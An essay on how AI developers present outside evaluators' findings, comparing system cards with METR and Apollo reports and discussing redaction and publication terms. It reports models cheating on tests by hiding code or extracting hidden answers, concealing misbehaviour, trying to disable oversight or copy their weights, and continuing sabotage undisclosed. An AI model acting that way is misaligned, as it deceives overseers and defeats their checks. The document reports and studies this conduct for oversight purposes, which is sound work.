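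The proposal's terms could add to the false comfort. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it in a scale of audits. A company could advertise that it had "passed an AI safety audit" after three weeks of tests by people who took its statements largely at face value. It would be safer to call that level a "review", the word American accountants use for limited assurance.

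The proposal warns that once a checklist exists, companies learn to satisfy it and auditors may stop looking for anything else. It recommends standardising the process but letting auditors choose methods and widen the scope when something looks wrong. Two auditors with more freedom are more likely to reach different conclusions, but that freedom still seems worthwhile while the science is young. In May, an auditor with a checklist might have confirmed that Anthropic had run a survey and reported the results, whereas METR asked whether the survey could show what Anthropic needed it to show.

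The last objection is that the developer decides what an auditor reviews and when. It can pick a claim that is easy to defend, and the auditor's opinion will cover only that claim. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August one.

Accountants must consider whether a client is offering only its most flattering part for examination, which somewhat limits the client's control over what they examine. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing auditors who would judge the whole company against outside standards and, at AAL-3, could investigate anything they chose. But a company can decline such an audit when it is voluntary and buy a narrower one. Unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires an audit of particular claims, the developer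 will keep most of its control over what an auditor examines.

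## What system cards and evaluators' own reports say about the same tests

Sometimes a developer and an outside evaluator both publish descriptions of the same tests. Readers can compare the two for some evidence of how much a developer's control over the text matters.

Few tests are described in both a system card and an evaluator's own report. The recent American models with an entry on METR's list of evaluations are GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR also evaluated Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, and in an earlier progress report METR (2025) mentioned work on Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Grok 4. None of these is on the list, and neither is Mythos 5.1.

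Comparing a handful of system cards with evaluators' own reports, nearly all from one evaluator, can show that a particular summary left something out, but not how often that happens across the industry. It also wouldn't reveal a finding that a company had persuaded an evaluator to drop from both texts.

| | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
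| Who wrote the passage in the card | METR, subject to Anthropic's edits | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What METR published itself | The same text | Its own report | Its own report |
| Length | Identical | Just under 200 words in the card, about 900 from METR | A few paragraphs in the card, a much longer report from METR |
| METR's access to the model | Remote access over 10 business days | The final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought | The model and its reasoning |
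| Main result as the developer gave it | Findings "consistent with" Anthropic's own view | No robust time horizon, but the model would not fully automate AI research | A time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and three risks judged unlikely |

### Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) published its summary on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version, which both published.

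Comparing the two copies therefore can't show what Anthropic changed. That would require METR's first draft, which neither party has published. The edits may have been trivial, and METR was willing to put its name to the result. But the GPT-5.6 Sol report, which OpenAI could have blocked, shows more about where the evaluator and the developer differ.

METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such tests can't measure how quickly Anthropic's staff had been working, so METR needed other information to answer the second question.

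METR called the evaluation preliminary. It wasn't checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it wasn't assessing the model's alignment.

These limits are easy to miss where Anthropic described METR's work in its own words. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers, and that the company's internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. It then adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." That is almost the sentence it used for Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, without METR's name. Neither of METR's questions was about replacing staff, though its tests have some bearing on that.

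Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as outside testers and, in the next sentence, reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's own alignment audit. A customer who read only the announcement could easily think METR was involved in that audit.

The card's phrase "consistent with" also allows for very different results. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the Opus 5.5 card contained an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Both that estimate and no speed-up at all are consistent with the pace not having doubled, and a reader of the front summary couldn't tell which was closer to the truth.

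Six weeks later, METR finished its longer assessment of Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic's September statement could still have been accurate, since AI may have caused most of a doubling without doubling the pace by itself. But thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Readers who were reassured by the September statement had reason to feel misled.

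### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol has a passage on METR's evaluation that can be compared with METR's full report. OpenAI labels the passage as its own summary and links to the report in the first line, so readers should not mistake it for METR's wording.

The most obvious difference is in the numbers. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted every attempt to cheat as a failure. Excluding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

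OpenAI gave no figure in its system card. It wrote that METR had detected an "unusually high" rate of cheating and so did not regard the result as robust. Leaving the numbers out is defensible, because 11.3 hours on its own would have looked far more solid than it was. But printing it next to the 270-hour figure would have shown readers of the card how much the result depends on the cheating.

METR also gave more detail about the cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

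METR had published three numbers, but the trade publication R&D World wrote that the cheating was so bad that METR "could not produce a number". OpenAI's vagueness may not be to blame, since the writer had evidently seen METR's text. This suggests that publishing a full report doesn't guarantee that people will describe it correctly.

OpenAI devotes more than a third of its summary to its own explanation for the cheating, suggesting that the behaviour "may reflect improved instruction following" and training that made the model more persistent. METR had said only that cheating can depend on the wording of prompts and task instructions as well as on the model's own tendencies.

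OpenAI introduces its view with "We believe", which is fair. But its claim about following instructions is hard to reconcile with METR's definition of cheating, which OpenAI repeats in the same passage, because that definition includes strategies the task forbids. Its claim about persistence is more convincing, and OpenAI says its internal experiments support it.

OpenAI also made a small mistake about the basis for METR's conclusion. Both texts report that METR didn't think Sol would enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, but OpenAI's version says METR relied on "other evaluation results and incident-reporting shared by OpenAI". METR did discuss the incidents, but as evidence of the model's behavior, not its capabilities. METR could have corrected the mistake quickly.

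On either account, METR had to rely on OpenAI's data after its own measurement failed. METR's view that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold doesn't establish OpenAI's stronger claim that Sol was below "High". OpenAI doesn't say that it does, but it doesn't point out the difference between the two claims.

The largest omission concerns alignment. METR noted that Sol had some openly undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misalignment.

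METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch these problems, it would probably catch worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model, sharing what it found, and not training the model on its chain of thought, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

METR then warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It thought no ordinary pre-release evaluation could rule this out, since doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

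OpenAI's summary omits both METR's praise and its warning. This suggests that OpenAI treated METR's work as a test of capability and cut the rest, since a company picking out the flattering parts would have kept the praise.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does report the UK institute's finding that Sol often played down its cheating in messages to users while calling it cheating in its reasoning. When the institute placed Sol in the middle of a sabotage attempt, Sol continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it to the user.

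Apollo's results in the card raise a question similar to METR's. Sol mentioned a possible alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the lower rate could mean either that Sol was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was harder to see.

A careful reader of the whole card would therefore learn that Sol sometimes conceals what it does, but METR's doubt about whether evaluations of this kind could keep detecting the problem appears only in METR's report. That doubt is a criticism of the method behind much of the card.

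Neither text gives the dates of METR's tests or how long they took.

### GPT-5 and the note on independence

A year earlier, OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5 was closer to the original. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* says METR considered three dangers: that the model might automate AI research, copy itself and survive outside human control (rogue replication), or strategically sabotage its developers' work. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

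In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI printed that estimate with METR's confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. It included METR's conclusion that each of the three dangers was unlikely and linked to the full report. It also passed on an awkward observation, that the model sometimes realised it was being tested and guessed that METR had written the task.

OpenAI was clearly able to write a short summary that kept the numbers and the caveats. This was probably easier for GPT-5 because METR's result was tidier than its result for Sol. The 2026 passage may be vaguer more because of the messy result than because of any decision to disclose less.

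In its report, METR also drew a conclusion beyond the three in the card, that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated research or rogue replication. METR built on its argument about GPT-5 in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, found no important changes in the model's design or training incentives, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. An evaluator's report can therefore be useful for assessing later models, whereas a developer has little reason to include in a system card an argument about models it hasn't released.

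METR opened its GPT-5 report with a note on its independence. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR said then that this wasn't true of any other report on its website. It has since used nearly the same note for Codex-Max and Sol, without that statement.

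In a footnote, METR said that the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone, and that it had an informal understanding, as it later did for Sol, that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts based on information that had since become public.

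This is useful, but it isn't a full redaction statement. METR says the changes didn't matter, without saying whether OpenAI removed anything or, if so, what kind of material. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about what would have been a problem.

OpenAI's summaries of METR's work on GPT-5 and Sol don't mention the approval right. The omission is understandable, since a company is unlikely to volunteer that it could have blocked the report it is citing. But someone who reads only the system card will probably think METR had more freedom than it did. METR was still pleased with the arrangement. It called the GPT-5 assessment a big step forward and said the work had inspired it to assess risks across the industry.

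### Publishing the advice and the reply

OpenAI published outside work on its gpt-oss models in another way. It trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method.

In its model card for gpt-oss, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that the reviewers had made 22 recommendations and that it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, with questions the model was unlikely to have seen in training.

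OpenAI also described the three urgent recommendations it hadn't adopted. One was to let the model make several attempts at every agent task and keep the best. OpenAI ran partial experiments, saw little improvement and didn't extend the approach to the other tests.

METR published its own summary of its recommendations and what OpenAI had done about them on 23 October, eleven weeks after the models came out. Thousands of people already had the weights, so the summary was too late to affect the release. But it shows what METR itself had asked for, whereas OpenAI's count of 22 combines the advice of several reviewers.

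Readers of this exchange can see why OpenAI didn't think several attempts per task would have made a real difference, and can decide whether they agree. For Opus 5.5, readers can't see any disagreement METR and Anthropic may have had, because the two agreed on the text.

Advice and replies are easier to publish when the subject is a method, because a company can accept or refuse each recommendation separately. A finding that a model conceals its misbehaviour doesn't divide into items like that. Still, OpenAI could have done something similar with its explanation for Sol's cheating, by printing METR's words first and its own comment underneath.

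METR also ran capability tests on the larger gpt-oss model, but it didn't repeat OpenAI's dangerous training as part of the review. Its agreement with parts of the method is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's results are correct.

### Apollo's tests of o1

OpenAI gave another evaluator's work fuller treatment in its system card for an earlier model, o1, released in December 2024. The card summarised Apollo's tests for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. When Apollo gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it would be shut down for pursuing that goal, the model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of runs. In another scenario it tried to copy what it believed were its own weights in 2% of cases, and when its goal differed from the user's, it manipulated data in 19% of cases.

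OpenAI also reported in the card that Apollo had found Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, as well as o1, capable of scheming. Apollo's own paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen et al., 2024), showed which models had schemed in which scenarios and included excerpts of their reasoning.

The two texts agree on the main finding, and the paper mostly adds detail. For instance, a reader who suspects that the models were only following a strongly worded goal can check that against the paper's excerpts.

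### What a complete account would include

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a reporting standard called STREAM for the documents that developers publish with their models. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies, and they supply a three-page template. The standard covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It asks developers to explain:

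- how the test relates to a realistic threat
- how they built and graded it
- what they did to get the model's best performance
- how the model scored, including the statistical uncertainty
- how people perform on the same test
- what they concluded from the results, and why

METR's software tasks are outside the standard's scope, but the same questions apply to OpenAI's passage on Sol. The passage says what METR's test measures and what METR concluded, but it omits the scores, the uncertainty, which version of the model METR tested, and whether its guardrails were on. METR's report covers all of these.

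STREAM is meant for developers and doesn't require a separate report by an outsider. A system card has room for this information, as OpenAI showed when it printed METR's estimate and confidence interval for GPT-5. Adding METR's three estimates for Sol, with their intervals, would have taken about two sentences.

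## Who may approve, redact or withhold an evaluator's report

OpenAI left METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol out of the system card. METR published them in its own report, but OpenAI could have blocked that report, and readers might then not have found the numbers anywhere.

The three positions first differ on how much control the developer should have over the text. People who want outside results in the system card can accept a fair amount, since readers know the document is the developer's. For people who want separate publication, a developer veto defeats much of the purpose, because the evaluator's name then appears on a text the developer has cleared. A formal opinion is incompatible with a veto, because an auditor must be free to write things the client doesn't like.

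Developers can have several kinds of power over an evaluator's report. A right to comment lets them point out mistakes, but the evaluator can ignore their comments. A right to redact lets them delete passages, and a right of approval lets them block the whole report. They can also withhold information from the evaluator, which keeps it out of the report without any redaction.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

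In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one of them, a tester may use its results for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial and discloses no confidential information without advance written permission. The tester must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing anything.

Confidential information covers almost anything the tester learns on the job about OpenAI's business, products or research, as well as the tester's own work and the terms of the contract. The exceptions are for information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that it properly got from someone else. Read literally, the contract requires a tester to get OpenAI's agreement before telling readers that OpenAI has an approval right. METR did tell its readers in the GPT-5 report, which OpenAI had approved.

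Anything a tester discovers by using a "non-public model" is also confidential. That term includes every version and snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the date the tester wants to publish. So even after OpenAI releases a model, results from an earlier checkpoint, or from a version without safeguards that the public never gets, stay confidential, and nobody else can reproduce them.

Another, less restrictive excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a generally available version. Confidentiality also ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, but that is longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

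Suppose a researcher with this second agreement tests a checkpoint in May and finds that it hides its mistakes in 12% of tasks. OpenAI trains the model further and releases it in June. The researcher repeats the test on the public version and gets 4%. The researcher can publish the 4% freely but needs approval to publish the 12%. A reader who saw only the lower figure wouldn't know that the rate had been 12% in May, or that further training had reduced it.

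OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the published clauses don't limit its reviews to those grounds, and they set no deadline for a reply, so a company could block a report by never answering. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this, and it has cleared several long reports, but testers rely on its goodwill as well as their contracts.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what OpenAI removed from the GPT-5 report: details and specific language from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI.

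These cuts are modest, though a sceptic might have wanted the longer extracts to check how METR had interpreted the model's behaviour. Sato thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public document that wasn't meant as robust formal oversight. By the same reasoning, the same review would be harder to defend if regulators or investors started treating such reports as oversight.

### Terms at other developers

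The Future of Life Institute collected publication terms for its 2025 index, partly from a survey of the companies. The answers cover that year's models, and some terms have changed since.

| Developer and model | Evaluators' freedom to publish | Who wrote the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | No approval needed for independent tests of the released model, but approval needed for pre-release work | OpenAI, or an excerpt agreed with the evaluator |
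| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After company review and possible redaction | Anthropic, which summarised the key findings |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None reported | Google DeepMind's own staff, using the evaluators' data |
| xAI, Grok 4 | After company review and possible redaction | Not reported |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No approval needed once the model is out | Not reported |

The institute found no mention of outside evaluators for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

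OpenAI's permission to test the released model independently adds little, since researchers without a contract can do much the same. Z.ai's terms look the most permissive, but they apply only after release, when a warning can no longer affect the decision to launch.

Google DeepMind kept the most control, because its own experts rated the harms and wrote the reports. Suppose an outside chemist thought one of the model's answers would seriously help a poisoner, but the company's expert rated the harm as minor. Readers would see the minor rating and wouldn't know that anyone had disagreed. But because the company didn't name any evaluators, nobody could mistake its account for a respected evaluator's endorsement.

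### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of how a right to redact affects a report. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

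thezvi, quoting METR, reports that Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, headcounts, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

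METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain. Its staff disagreed about it, though most of those who worked on the project held this view.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

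That figure depends on how one does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

According to thezvi, access to unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9, and someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

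METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR found such answers hard to interpret. If they were accurate, most of the extra productivity wasn't turning into faster progress.

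METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of significant ones, but its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from the public version. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

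METR acknowledged that the public couldn't easily assess the evidence, compare it with other sources and reach its own conclusions. People would therefore have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal, given the stakes.

thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks, which bear on whether the speed-up will continue. Whether it continues may matter more than its present size. Readers therefore have to trust METR on this question without seeing why it had repeatedly changed its mind.

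Readers can also fill the gaps with what they expect. Thezvi, who thinks the situation is grim, takes METR to be implying that there is a stronger case than it could publish. But METR had called much of that evidence ambiguous, so a sceptic could just as easily suppose the missing pages were inconclusive.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its powers to suppress criticism. On the same day, METR published its view that the August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the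 true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR couldn't make Anthropic rewrite the sentence, but Anthropic let METR tell the public what was wrong with it.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate an embarrassing conclusion about its safety claims, but weaker evidence that it would tolerate one that hurt its business. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may not mind hearing that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before.

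### Anthropic's reasons and the case for showing the evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish cited both safety and commercial sensitivity. He called the decision a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

The safety reason is plausible. If a new training method had cut the cost of a model by a third, publishing it would help every competitor. But deleting it would also protect Anthropic's profits, so an outsider can't tell which reason Anthropic acted on in a particular case. The safety argument is weaker for evidence, such as the benchmark index, that shows how fast research is moving without showing how to copy it. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that index.

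Six weeks before METR's report appeared, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

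Part of her argument is that if evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and companies could choose the friendly evaluators. She also wants scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, to know enough to help set safety standards.

Cotra's other reason conflicts with Anthropic's. She points out that AI companies mostly learn about one another's work from public documents, and she wants those documents to be detailed enough for a competitor to copy a safety practice. That makes sense for a method of monitoring AI agents, but Anthropic wants to prevent competitors from copying a method of speeding up AI research. Evidence about this risk often also shows how to build better models. A person familiar with talks between evaluators and AI companies described the same problem to Reuters, as reported in NDTV's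 *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Her essay also challenges people who want formal opinions. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that outsiders should focus on producing new evidence. She accepts that full openness is impossible. For its investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, METR published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

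A second qualified reader could see the unredacted text, which would avoid both publishing everything and trusting one evaluator. A payroll company's clients can similarly read its full SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement. Thezvi would have Congress subpoena Anthropic and obtain the full METR report. A second evaluator or a government institute could review the report with less confrontation and tell the public whether it agreed with METR's reading of the evidence, while keeping the details of how to speed up research private.

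### How a redaction statement works

A redaction statement tells readers what the developer was entitled to remove, whether it removed anything, and whether the conclusions depend on what is missing. A good one also describes the missing material in general terms, so that readers can see which conclusions have lost supporting evidence.

METR's statements about redactions have varied with its agreements. For its August 2026 investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" (quoted in noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). In its November review of the automated research section of Anthropic's risk report, METR said it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

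| METR's work | The developer's power over the text | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | OpenAI could block it | That OpenAI had reviewed it without changing the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies could withhold their non-public facts but not block the report | Whether they had removed anything important |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Whether it had removed anything important |
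| Test of OpenAI's monitoring system, October 2026 | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Anthropic's pace of research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether it had done so, and whether findings depended on it |

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and said they expected more transparency in future, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

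That case shows why the right to mention redactions matters. Without it, readers can't tell a heavily cut summary from an untouched one. The right also discourages developers from deleting things. People who read METR's findings also learned of Anthropic's redactions, and McCandlish had to defend them in public the same day.

A redaction statement depends on the evaluator's judgement of what is important, as the Frontier Risk Report showed. But METR was willing to say that a report had lost most of its best evidence, which makes its more reassuring statements easier to believe. One of these is its earlier finding, in a review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, that the company's redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025).

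### Redactions compared with limits on an audit

Redacting an evaluator's report differs from restricting an audit, though the statements that disclose them can look alike. A client that restricts an audit keeps evidence from the auditor. METR had read the pages that Anthropic deleted, so the deletions didn't weaken METR's grounds for its conclusion, but they gave readers less reason to believe it.

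METR had to avoid some interview topics, and Anthropic wouldn't show it certain items. An auditor would have treated these as limits on the assessment and asked whether they could hide something big enough to change the conclusion. These limits deserve at least as much attention as the redactions, but they received far less.

Auditors don't publish most of their evidence either. Investors never see the invoices, but they accept the auditor's opinion because the criteria are published, a regulator can inspect the records, and careless auditors can be sued. METR's readers have none of these safeguards. Until they do, they have to rely more on published evidence than investors do, so removing it does more damage.

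An auditor who explains a critical audit matter decides how much private information the explanation needs, but Anthropic made that decision for METR's report.

### Proposals for minimum terms

Incidents are a hard case for publication terms because a company whose AI has just broken into someone else's system has a lot to lose from a frank account. In July 2026 METR published a post on how outsiders should investigate such cases and share their findings. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour.

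For METR's August investigation, OpenAI provided more than 70,000 messages and files from the board that the agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. But the agreed scope left out earlier episodes during training, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. A redaction statement can't make up for a narrow scope, since a company has no need to delete findings on questions that nobody examined. OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, which METR didn't see before publication, so readers at least had two accounts to compare.

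By autumn, evaluators and developers were negotiating over more permanent access. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

The next day Anthropic announced the terms for the six METR employees it was embedding. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

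These terms are much better than those for the November assessment, which Anthropic and METR had begun separately and earlier, and from which Anthropic could remove anything non-public. How much better depends on which categories of information Anthropic may remove now. CNA mentions customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If those are the only categories, METR could probably have published much of what Anthropic cut in November under these terms. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to make public. A category that covered such information would let Anthropic make many of the same cuts again.

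Most evaluators won't get METR's terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

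Anthropic lists freedom to publish among the four things an evaluator needs, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. SecureBio's arrangement falls short of that standard. Anthropic has a good reason to check the text, because a careless sentence about biology could do real harm. But a right to redact dangerous details would be enough for that, so Anthropic wouldn't need the power to stop the whole review.

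Other companies' promises are less specific. OpenAI has said it will take a similar approach to embedded evaluators, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge and still bar evaluators from revealing what had been cut, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood in the monitoring test.

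A deadline would strengthen any of these terms. A contract could formalize the week's notice that METR gave before the Frontier Risk Report by treating silence after a fixed period as consent. Disputed redactions are harder to settle. If METR publicly objects to one, readers will have to decide whether to believe METR or Anthropic about a passage they can't see, unless the two agree on a third party who can read it.

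## What other fields show about placement, selection and payment

If METR and Anthropic asked a third party to read a disputed passage, someone would have to choose and pay that third party, which might influence the verdict. If choosing and paying an evaluator influences the findings enough, where the report appears and who can edit it may hardly matter. Researchers in medicine, pollution control and finance have measured some of these effects separately.

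### The same drug trials in two places

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. The company registers the trials it will rely on and states in advance how it will measure and analyse the results. After the trials, it gives the data to the FDA. The agency's statisticians run their own analysis, and its staff write a review. The trial may also appear in a medical journal, where doctors are more likely to see it.

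*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what journals published about them. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals never published 22, presented 11 as positive, and reported three in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive.

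Nine of the 11 misleading articles left out the disappointing result on the main outcome named in advance. The other two put a more favourable result ahead of it.

The drugs also looked stronger in the journals, where their average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone give an average of 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the gap came from leaving out unpublished trials and 0.04 from how the articles presented the published ones.

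These differences reflect more than placement. FDA staff wrote the reviews, knew about the trials before they started, and had the data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies and authors had held back the missing trials or journal editors had rejected them. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of who controls the account and who knows which tests took place than about the effect of where the account appears.

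Placement mattered in one way, because the FDA's reviews couldn't correct the impression of doctors who never saw them. For the eight older drugs, the researchers had to use paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Readers could just as easily miss an evaluator's separate report if the system card didn't link to it.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 unsuccessful ones (47%), compared with 11% of the unsuccessful trials of the older drugs (counted slightly differently than in 2008). The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers included only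 the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

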